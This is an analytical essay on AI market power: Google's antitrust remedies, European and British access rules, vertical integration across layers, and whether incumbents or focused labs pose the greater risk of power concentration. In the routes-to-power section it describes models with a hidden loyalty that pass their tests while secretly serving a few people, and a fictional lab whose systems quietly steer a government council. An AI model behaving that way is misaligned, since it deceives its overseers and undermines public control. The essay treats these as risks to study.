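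Selling part of an integrated company could defeat the purpose of breaking it up if the buyer is also powerful. An OpenAI executive testified in 2025 that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome, which would have given one of the most popular AI developers a browser with billions of users. The court could instead give Alphabet's shareholders shares in a new company. But if the new company kept Alphabet's voting rules, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would hold most of the votes in both. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller similarly kept a large stake in each successor company. A separation meant to spread political power would therefore have to change who holds the votes as well as which company owns each business.

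The technical argument against a breakup is strongest for products such as Chrome that depend on dozens of internal Google services. It is weaker for layers that Google already rents or sells to outsiders. The larger obstacle there is legal, because no court has found that Google broke the law in those layers.

### Access rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives regulators another way to act. It imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof that they have broken competition law. In July 2026 the European Commission used it to require Google to share search data with competitors and open parts of Android to other companies' AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

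A chatbot provider can receive the European data if its chatbot includes a search engine and has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and if the provider passes financial and security checks. The provider may use the data for grounding, but not to train a general AI model or copy Google's results. Google can charge only enough to recover its costs. It doesn't have to share its ranking formulas, and it must remove rare queries that might identify someone. Removing them protects privacy, but it also withholds some of the data that competitors most need, because Google's advantage is largest in rare searches.

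*Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) describes the American requirement as substantially narrower than the Commission's proposal. The European decision on Android also addresses the advantage that Google's own assistant has on Android phones, which Mehta left alone. The decision could help a company such as OpenAI offer an assistant that does more on an Android phone than an ordinary app can.

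Britain has a similar law, under which its competition regulator can set conduct rules for companies with "strategic market status". The regulator gave Google that status for search in October 2025, and included AI summaries and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries. Mehta had refused a similar request because Google's offence had nothing to do with publishers, but the British regulator does not need to find an offence before it sets rules.

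Cooper and Arnao argue from history that access can work without a break-up. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T agreed to license its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Later research found that the licences increased follow-on innovation by about 12 per cent, but that the gains came outside telecommunications, in industries where AT&T did not compete with the companies using its patents. Within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out, the licences had no measurable effect. Google, by contrast, would be sharing its data with companies that compete directly with it in search and AI.

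## Whether the question of the single chokepoint still matters

Courts that ruled against Google have mostly changed how it distributes its products and have left its chips, cloud and models alone. The same large technology companies now operate in most of these layers, so a company that lost one would often still have several others.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
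| Alphabet | TPUs, for itself and for sale | Third largest | Gemini, at or near the frontier | Search, Android, Chrome, YouTube |
| Microsoft | Maia, in small numbers | Second largest | MAI; licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 | Windows, Office |
| Amazon | Trainium | Largest | Nova; also sells partners' models | Alexa, shopping site |
| Meta | Some of its own, mostly Nvidia's | No cloud business in early 2026 | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
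| Nvidia | About 86% of the market | No large public cloud | Nemotron, free to download | Hugging Face (purchase agreed), for developers |
| Apple | For its own devices | Private Cloud Compute, not for rent | Built with Google | iPhone, App Store, Siri |
| SpaceX | Buys Nvidia's | Colossus, rented to competitors | Grok | X, Grok Build (formerly Cursor) |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu | Leads China's AI cloud market | Qwen | Shopping sites, Qwen app |
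| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei Cloud | Pangu, mainly for industry | Phones running HarmonyOS |
| OpenAI | Designing one with Broadcom | Rents | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Buys TPUs | Rents | Claude | Mostly businesses and developers |

The table includes any working business, however weak. By that generous standard, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei each have their own business in every column, as does Baidu on a smaller scale.

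### The case for dropping the question

If one company is in every layer, the search for the chokepoint may seem unnecessary. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Whoever holds the chokepoint has power over those who need it.
2. Alphabet holds every layer that might be the chokepoint.
3. So Alphabet has power whichever layer it is.
4. So, where Alphabet is concerned, it makes no difference which layer it is.

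Cuofano (2025) comes close to this argument in *Google's Three-Layer AI Monopoly*. He writes that people still imagine a separate contest for profits in each layer, and that Google has made this view "obsolete" by owning infrastructure, models and applications together.

Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief asking the appeals court for stronger remedies in the search case, make a more careful version of this argument. They conclude that "Google wins either way" because it would profit from a victory for Gemini, but also from one for Anthropic or OpenAI, which both buy computing from it.

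They may be right about the profits, but profiting from a model is different from controlling it. If Claude became the one model that everybody needed, Google would earn a great deal from its shares in Anthropic and its TPUs. It could not decide what Claude may be used for or who may buy it, because its shares carried no votes when court filings disclosed them in 2025. Google could threaten to stop supplying TPUs, but Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon and SpaceX.

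### Holding a layer and dominating it

The argument uses "holds" in two senses. A company holds a chokepoint if it controls a supply that others cannot soon replace. It holds a layer, as Alphabet does, if it owns a working business there. Owning a business in every layer does not give a company control of supply in any layer where competitors could soon replace what it sells.

Hopkins and colleagues conflate integration with monopoly when they describe vertical integration as a single firm controlling an entire production chain, "thereby creating a monopoly". Alphabet operates at all four layers without having a monopoly in each. It has about 14 per cent of the cloud market, and Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that it earned 21 per cent of the revenue from selling access to models in December 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned 67 per cent. Nvidia sells far more AI chips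 than Alphabet does. American courts have found that Google has monopolies only in distribution.

Cen and colleagues' network of AI companies shows the same pattern. They used an algorithm to group organisations that share many of the same partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. Google came first overall with 574, ahead of OpenAI with 496. When they repeated this for computing and hardware alone, Nvidia had 165 such partners, while Google and Microsoft each had 46. For models, OpenAI had 213 and Google 177. Google therefore has the most outside partners overall but leads in neither computing nor models, the layers where people most often look for the chokepoint.

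These counts give a small pilot project the same weight as a billion-dollar contract. They may also overstate Google's position, because the researchers searched for Google AI and DeepMind separately and merged the results, while most other companies had one search each. Even with this possible advantage, Google came a distant third in computing.

Alphabet also doesn't own every layer that might be the chokepoint. It relies on other companies for chip manufacture, fast memory and lithography, all of which are far more concentrated than cloud computing or models. According to Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, TSMC admitted in early 2026 that it had invested too little to meet demand for AI chips. A shortage at TSMC may also hurt Google's competitors, but it need not hurt everyone equally, because TSMC decides who gets the scarce capacity.

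Even within Alphabet, it matters which layer is scarce, because vertical integration "moves the scarcity inside the house", as the newsletter ARPU puts it. In Kantrowitz's autumn 2026 interview, *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai said that Google's cloud business was always "forgoing short-term revenues" so that the company could develop frontier models. He is betting that a leading model will be worth more than the cloud sales he gives up, which will prove an expensive mistake if models turn out to be much alike.

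### Whether customers have somewhere else to go

A chokepoint gives a company little power if its customers can switch to a competitor, and the obvious competitors are the other companies that own several layers of the AI business. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Microsoft recently gained the right to sell Claude, which Amazon and Google already sold, and that Amazon gained the right to sell OpenAI's models. A business that uses Claude can now leave any one of the three largest clouds and keep its model, though Google is the only one of the three that sells Gemini.

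There are alternatives in chips too. The newsletter TheSequence (2026) considers Google the closest equivalent to Nvidia's combination of chips, software and systems, but not the only alternative, given AMD and Amazon.

Some of these alternatives are less separate than they look because, as Marciniak notes, competing models may share a cloud or a chip supplier. If a company replaces Gemini with Claude to reduce its dependence on Google, its requests may still run on Google's TPUs. Customers can rarely tell whether this is happening, because they would need to know which data centre handles each request.

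### Who still needs an answer

Customers need to know which part of an AI service to back up. Suppose a hospital can afford a second supplier for only one part. If it is most worried about losing the model, its software should be able to send requests to another developer's model. If it is more worried about losing the cloud, it needs a second host with copies of its records and programs, because a second model would not help if both models ran in the data centre that failed.

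Regulators have to decide where to act first, because a government with limited staff and political support cannot pursue every proposal at once. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists four chokepoints: computing, data, access to models and distribution. Its first policy goal is more competition among computing providers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also treated computing as central in 2023, calling it "profoundly monopolized at key points". Ramzanali and Thayer want to break up Google, perhaps by separating its search service. These proposals are compatible, but the order matters because making Google sell its search engine would do nothing about a shortage of chips.

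A company with only one layer has the most to gain from identifying the chokepoint correctly, because it has to decide which supplier to replace. Cursor was in this position before SpaceX bought it. Its programming tool relied on expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold competing tools. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and trained it further on data from its own users. Programmers could use the result, Composer 2.5, for routine work and save the expensive models for difficult design problems. Cursor had replaced its suppliers where substitutes were good enough, so OpenAI's later threat could hurt it only in the remaining cases.

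### A quarter of everything, or most of one thing

A hypothetical example shows what a company gains by being in every layer. Suppose one layer will turn out to be decisive, but nobody yet knows which. The chances are 30 per cent for chips, 20 per cent for cloud, 30 per cent for models and 20 per cent for distribution. One company, Broad, has a quarter of every layer. Another, Deep, has 80 per cent of chips and nothing else.

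| Decisive layer | Chance | Broad's share | Deep's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30% | 25% | 80% |
| Cloud | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Models | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Distribution | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | 24% |

The averages are almost the same, but Broad always has a quarter of whatever matters, so it is never shut out and never dominant. Deep dominates three times in ten and otherwise has nothing. As the argument claims, Broad's share is the same however the chokepoint question is answered, but that share would rarely let it dictate terms to anyone.

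Which company outsiders should fear more depends on how power grows with market share. If power is proportional to share, the two are about equally worrying. But a seller with 80 per cent of a market usually has far more than three times the power of a seller with 25 per cent, because its customers have almost no alternative. The concentration index accounts for this by squaring the shares. Broad always adds 25², or 625, to the index of the decisive layer, while Deep adds 80², or 6,400, three times in ten. Deep's average is therefore 1,920, which makes it about three times as dangerous as Broad by this measure.

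Nvidia is a rough equivalent of Deep, but Alphabet is less even than Broad. It has about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, 14 per cent of the cloud market and 21 per cent of the revenue from access to models. In 2020 it had 89 per cent of American searches. These figures measure different things, and search is a generous stand-in for distribution as a whole, but they can go into the same calculation:

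0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 21 + 0.2 × 89 = 34.4

More than half of Alphabet's average comes from distribution. If Google's share of distribution were 40 per cent instead of 89, the average would fall to 24.6, slightly below Broad's. Alphabet is therefore exceptional mainly because it combines moderate positions in three layers with a dominant one in distribution.

The example treats the chances as fixed, but large companies can change them. When a company gives away a good model, models become less scarce, and customers choose more by price, convenience and which product is already in front of them. Suppose this moves ten points of probability from models to distribution. Broad's average stays at 25 per cent, while Alphabet's rises by 0.1 × (89 − 21), or 6.8 points, to 41.2. Google has other reasons to offer Hydrogen free in Search and the Gemini app, but it also benefits if people stop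 caring which model they use. Nvidia gains in a similar way when free models increase demand for its chips. The question of the single chokepoint therefore still matters to Alphabet, which has a reason to influence the answer.

Thompson argued for something like Deep's strategy in Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization*, written when Gemini 1.5 was Google's newest model. He started from the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory that while a product is not yet good enough, a company that designs all its parts together has an advantage, because its engineers can adjust each part to suit the others. Once the product is good enough, according to the theory, customers prefer to combine standard parts from different makers. Thompson had long doubted that this second stage comes for devices such as phones, whose buyers will pay for parts that work well together. But he expected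 models to become similar enough that the biggest gains would go to companies whose product everyone used at one layer, and left it to Google "to prove me wrong".

Thompson allowed for one exception. Google's integration would become a larger advantage if approaching human-level AI required getting every possible efficiency out of chips, data centres and models. Events since then have not settled the matter, because Google designs its chips and models together but also sells the chips to Anthropic and offers Claude in its cloud. If these outside sales account for much of Google Cloud's growth, that growth supports Thompson's view as much as it supports integration.

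### Outside vetoes

Despite these objections, a company that owns every layer still needs permission from fewer other companies, even if it dominates none of the layers. This gives it little power over prices but may matter a great deal for its political power.

Suppose the developer of a popular chatbot decides to slant its answers before an election. It buys chips from one company, rents data centres from another and reaches its users through a third, and cannot replace any of them in time. If each of the three learns of the plan and has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing to help, the chance that all three agree and the plan goes ahead is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A company that owns all four layers needs only its own managers to agree.

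Specialists' ability to stop a dishonest developer by refusing to work with it depends on their being hard to replace. Suppose the developer could choose among four companies in each of the other three layers, and each company independently had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. The developer would have a 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, chance of finding a willing company in any one layer, and about an 82 per cent chance of finding one in all three. Competition therefore makes it easier for developers to get around refusals, whether those refusals are unfair or justified.

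If an outsider controls a chokepoint, it has a veto over the developers that depend on it, so looking for the chokepoint also means looking for whoever could stop a developer. The answer still depends on the layer for a company such as OpenAI, but much less so for Alphabet, because it supplies itself at every layer.

Real suppliers are weaker checks than the ones in the example, because they often do not know what their customers are doing. Nvidia cannot tell what someone trains on a chip it has already sold. A cloud company promises its customers privacy and may not look at what they run. App stores can see how a chatbot behaves in public, but a slight political bias is hard to prove. The refusals most often reported in AI have also served the refusing company's own business, as when Meta kept rival assistants off WhatsApp.

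Still, outside companies have sometimes stopped a service they considered dangerous. After the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it, saying that it had failed to deal with posts encouraging violence. Parler was offline within a few days and returned with another host in about five weeks. Apple readmitted it in May, after it changed how it moderated posts, and Google waited until September 2022. Parler could replace its cloud provider much more easily than it could the two app stores, and the stores' refusal did more to change its behaviour.

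Nobody could do the same to Gemini. Google owns the cloud that Gemini runs on and the Android app store. Apple could remove the Gemini app from iPhones, but people could still use it in a web browser, and Apple would be in a dispute with the supplier of its assistant.

The remaining vetoes over Alphabet mostly work slowly. If TSMC stopped making TPUs, Google would fall behind only over months or years, which would be too slow to stop a plan that takes a month. Governments can act faster through an emergency court order, but only if they know what is happening and object to it.

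Alphabet's employees may be able to restrain it more quickly. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the company can also replace employees. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against its cloud agreement with Israel, and it kept the agreement.

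## Large incumbents or focused labs as the greater risk

Alphabet and Microsoft are diversified incumbents, established technology companies for which AI is one business among several. OpenAI and Anthropic are focused labs, whose main business is developing frontier models. Incumbents have more money and more users, and fewer outsiders could stop them. But writers concerned about extreme power concentration worry most about a company getting far ahead in AI itself, which either kind could do. Which kind poses the greater risk depends on how a company would turn AI into political power and how fast AI improves.

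### Five routes to concentrated power

Hadshar has written about these dangers in several places, including a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. Her profile for 80,000 Hours groups them into seizures of power, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand events. To compare companies, it helps to divide them more finely:

1. Private lead: a developer uses its AI to do AI research, and the better AI that results does more research, until competitors cannot catch up.
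2. Hidden loyalty: a model passes its tests but secretly serves one person or a small group, including after governments and armies have adopted it.
3. Economic dominance: a company becomes rich enough to buy influence over governments or to ignore them.
4. Influence over opinion: a company's AI shapes what people believe, so that they do not notice a loss of power or cannot organise against it.
5. State dependence: a government cannot function without the company, and so cannot easily refuse it.

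Hadshar told Qureshi that such dynamics would probably reinforce one another. For example, a rich company can buy political influence, and confused voters are less likely to object. Her profile treats AI companies as one group, so whether incumbents or labs are better placed on each route is a judgement about particular companies.

### Who has the computing for a private lead

A company that wants its AI to do research needs chips to run it and to test its ideas. Incumbents own most of the chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the developers of frontier models were using in December 2025. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

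| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 |
| Meta's AI lab | 996 | 606 to 1,638 |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 615 | 551 to 700 |

Google owned about three times as much computing capacity as OpenAI used, but Google's AI lab may have had slightly less than OpenAI. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Search, YouTube and advertising use some of the rest. Meta also uses its chips to select the videos and advertisements in its apps.

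The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guessed in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million were running at the time, so the five used about 38 per cent. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to half. Recommendation systems, image and video generators, and smaller developers probably use much of the rest. Epoch AI describes these figures as more tentative than its usual work.

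OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the two labs started with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip factories did.

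The labs also spend much of their computing budgets on research. Anthropic used at least 66 per cent of its budget in the first half of 2026 for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI divided its budget about equally between research and serving users in 2025. Applied to the December estimates, those proportions give OpenAI about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 790,000. The two were therefore much closer in research computing than in total computing, although the comparison is rough because the percentages come from different periods.

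Google can move chips to DeepMind from its other businesses, a reserve that focused labs lack. If it had given DeepMind every chip it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's computing power would have been about two and a half times larger. Google would have to break contracts with cloud customers and cripple its own products, so it would do this only if it expected an enormous gain. A focused lab that wanted more computing power would have to ask its suppliers for more chips, and the largest suppliers have competing labs of their own.

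However, a lab has a stronger motive to try. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Google could lose that race and still earn money from advertising. On this route the labs are slightly ahead, and Google is the incumbent closest to them.

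### Who could order a hidden loyalty

A developer that wanted a model to secretly serve its chief executive would have to train it to behave normally whenever anyone was checking. Today's models help to build tomorrow's, and the profile describes how a loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors until one of them was running a government's security systems or an army's drones. Outsiders would find the loyalty hardest to detect if the developer's AI were much better than the AI they used to check it.

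A company that builds on a partner's model would unknowingly pass on any hidden loyalty in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so a loyalty hidden in Claude could reach the customers of all three. Gemini reaches more people, but mostly through Google. Focused labs are therefore well placed to spread a hidden loyalty to organisations that would never knowingly depend on them.

The number of people who would have to agree also matters, and Anthropic has unusual rules about this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in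 the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

The Trust's board majority may not give it control. It chooses three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, choose three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the founders and the Trust fell out, the board could split three against three, and the Trust alone could not replace the seventh director, who would have the deciding vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks its trustees are better suited to ordinary good governance than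 to AI safety.

Still, no founder of Anthropic has Musk's power. Each has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a founder with improper plans would have to persuade several others. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", so its nominating committee doesn't have to be fully independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

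A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, but OpenAI's history suggests that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive can fail if the employees and the largest investor want him to stay. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered him a job, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and he was back within five days.

Shareholders can replace the boards of Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, while Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and two founders control Alphabet. The labs are slightly better placed on this route because other companies install their models. But who holds the votes probably matters more than whether the company is an incumbent or a lab.

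### How the labs are adding layers

The labs' weakness is their reliance on suppliers, which both are trying to reduce. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Later that year it bought io, a device company co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, and released its own web browser. It also agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that all its data centres together used at the end of 2025. If these projects succeed, OpenAI will have a business in every layer by the end of the decade. Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026, although it has confidentially filed to do so, according to Tom's Hardware.

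Anthropic has instead spread its orders, using chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and renting data centres from several companies, including SpaceX. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it also plans to set up its own data centres. Using chips from four designers protects Anthropic from a dispute with any one of them, but not from trouble at TSMC, which Anthropic's prospectus lists among the main risks (Financial Express).

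Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At the opening price the company was worth around $2 trillion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six supply Anthropic or make parts of what it uses, so some of that money will return to them as payment for computing. Shares that Anthropic issues mainly to business partners carry no votes, which limits suppliers' influence as shareholders.

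Google, Amazon and Microsoft have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing. It made 48 per cent of its sales in the first half of 2026 through the three companies' clouds, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). The cloud companies bill the customers and keep a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they can see some of its prices and could favour their own models.

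Cutting Anthropic off would be expensive for Amazon and Google. Each owned shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost each more than $10 billion. Their power to cut it off is therefore better suited to winning a dispute about prices than to stopping a plan they consider dangerous, unless they are willing to accept that loss.

Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases as of the end of September. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within a year, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale. The later bills are harder to cover. Tom's Hardware calculated that the five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything, which is one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

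### Money, opinion and the state

Incumbents have the advantage in economic dominance for now. Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times Anthropic's $17 billion, and Anthropic made a small operating loss. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in that quarter alone, while Alphabet's grew by 25 per cent in a year. Anthropic is unlikely to sustain that pace, which would bring it to Alphabet's current revenue in about 16 months, because its growth had already slowed from about 144 per cent in the previous quarter.

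Hadshar's economic argument is partly about today's revenue and partly about how AI could let companies grow. A billionaire who wants more work done has to find people who are willing and able to do it, and large organisations become inefficient. AI removes most of these limits, because a company with enough chips can run more copies of the same system. She imagines some companies becoming equivalent to firms ten or a hundred times their size while others stay as they are. That would favour whoever owned the chips, unless a lab had models so much better that it got far more work out of each chip.

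She also compares a state funded by taxes on AI companies to an autocracy funded by oil. Such a state has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content, because it no longer needs their work. Either kind of company could have this effect, but incumbents already pay a lot of tax, while the labs would first have to become very profitable.

Incumbents also reach the most people, since Google's AI summaries and Meta's apps each have billions of users. OpenAI comes closest among the labs, with around a billion. People who ask ChatGPT how to vote may find its answer more persuasive than a summary above search results, because they chose to ask.

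However, a company's influence may depend more on who uses its AI than on how many people do. Hadshar argued in the interview that some small groups, such as journalists and Supreme Court judges, play an outsized role in restraining the powerful. If events move so fast that these people need AI to sort the information reaching them, a bias in their tools could matter more than a bias in a popular app. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and professionals, so its influence on opinion could grow without a large public audience.

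The state depends more on incumbents than on labs because classified clouds are harder to replace than the models running on them. But in the fictional story that opens the 80,000 Hours profile, the state comes to depend on a lab. The lab gets ahead in AI research, and the government gathers all American AI work under one council. The lab takes three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Years later, the lab's systems are quietly steering the council's decisions. The state's dependence in that story follows from the lab's research lead, so a lab would not need to own a classified cloud at the start.

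### The ranking

| Route | Better placed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Private lead | Labs, narrowly | More computing in use, faster growth and more to lose by coming second; Google is close and has a reserve |
| Hidden loyalty | Labs, narrowly | Other companies install their models; founders' control matters more than company type |
| Economic dominance | Incumbents | Far higher profits; they own the chips |
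| Influence over opinion | Incumbents | Billions of users; OpenAI is the exception among labs |
| State dependence | Incumbents | Classified clouds take longer to replace than models |

Incumbents are ahead on three routes and labs on two, but the count means little because some routes matter more than others. A company with a large and lasting private lead could use it to pursue all the other routes. It could sell services that nobody else could offer, advise the government, and build models whose loyalties nobody else could check.

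### Whether size makes a company safer

People who think incumbents are safer can point out that regulators and judges already supervise parts of Google's business, and that Google has hundreds of billions of dollars of ordinary revenue to lose in a scandal. Google also had a reputation for caution. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, but it was OpenAI that released a hugely popular chatbot in November 2022.

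That caution did not last long. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps incumbents are slow only until a lab threatens their main business. Regulation is also slow, and aimed mostly at competition. The judge in the search case can make Google share data but has no authority to find out what its best unreleased model can do.

One argument that labs are safer is that they are easier to stop. In the summer of 2026 an official order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes a software executive who said the only way to comply in time was to switch those models off for everyone. Anthropic obeyed. Customers who had prepared a replacement barely noticed, but the others had to scramble, which suggests that the same step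 will be harder to take as more businesses come to rely on one lab. In a survey of 500 American executives, 47 per cent told Zapier that their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down. Zapier sells automation software that connects to many suppliers, so it has some interest in the result.

Labs' stated purposes are another reason to trust them, but they are harder to assess. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic had already shown that it would resist the Pentagon despite some harm to itself. But Mowshowitz found that its prospectus makes a broader slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining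 in, though letting outside evaluators work inside the company is exempt from that condition. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. It will become more costly each year for Anthropic, which has $895 billion of commitments.

Labs are more dangerous than incumbents in one respect, whatever their founders intend. A lab has no other large business to fall back on, so slowing down threatens its survival. An incumbent's managers can delay a model without threatening the company's survival, though they may choose not to, as Google's release of Bard showed.

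Weakening one kind of company can also strengthen the other. The labs' suppliers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A rule that forced those companies to sell computing on equal terms would protect labs from unfair treatment, but it would also remove an outside check on them, the suppliers' power to refuse service. Without the rule, that check remains, but the labs' largest competitors control it. Hadshar's profile makes a similar point that government officials with more control over AI companies can more easily prevent a company from seizing power, or use its AI to seize power themselves.

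### How the speed of progress changes the order

Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration, though she would still expect some companies to have a lot of influence, within the historical range. In that case incumbents would be the greater concern, mainly for competition authorities. Models would become more alike, which would favour Google and Microsoft over a lab with no other income.

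If AI improves steadily but no developer stays far ahead, incumbents are still the greater risk, and the stakes are higher. AI would do more of the economy's work, and the owners of chips, data centres and distribution would collect much of the value. Most people's work would become less valuable, so they would have less bargaining power to restrain those owners.

The order could reverse if AI research feeds on itself. Suppose the chance of a company gaining extreme power is as follows, with all four figures invented for illustration:

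| | Labs | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gains a lasting lead | 6% | 4% |
| No developer does | 0.5% | 1% |

If the chance of a lasting lead is 10 per cent, the total risk is 1.05 per cent from labs and 1.3 per cent from incumbents. At 20 per cent, both risks are 1.6 per cent. At 40 per cent, the risk is 2.7 per cent from labs and 2.2 per cent from incumbents. Someone can therefore think a lasting lead is unlikely and still worry more about labs, because such a lead would make harm from labs much more probable.

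The top row also depends on what limits automated research. If progress comes mostly from new ideas that need few chips to test, the first lab to automate research could stay ahead of richer companies. If it comes mostly from very large experiments, whoever can assemble the most chips has the advantage, and Google could move its reserve to DeepMind faster than a lab could persuade anyone to sell it more. Swapping the 6 and the 4 in the table to reflect this second case would make incumbents the greater risk, however likely a lasting lead was. Epoch AI's forecast that the labs will soon run short of spare chips to buy somewhat supports the second case, though a lead gained before the shortage might already be large enough to last.

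Which companies count as focused labs also depends on when AI research is automated. OpenAI's own chips are due to be in place by the end of 2029, and Anthropic's commitments run into the 2030s. If automation takes that long, OpenAI may by then own chips, data centres, a device and a billion-user app, and the company with the best model could itself be a large incumbent.
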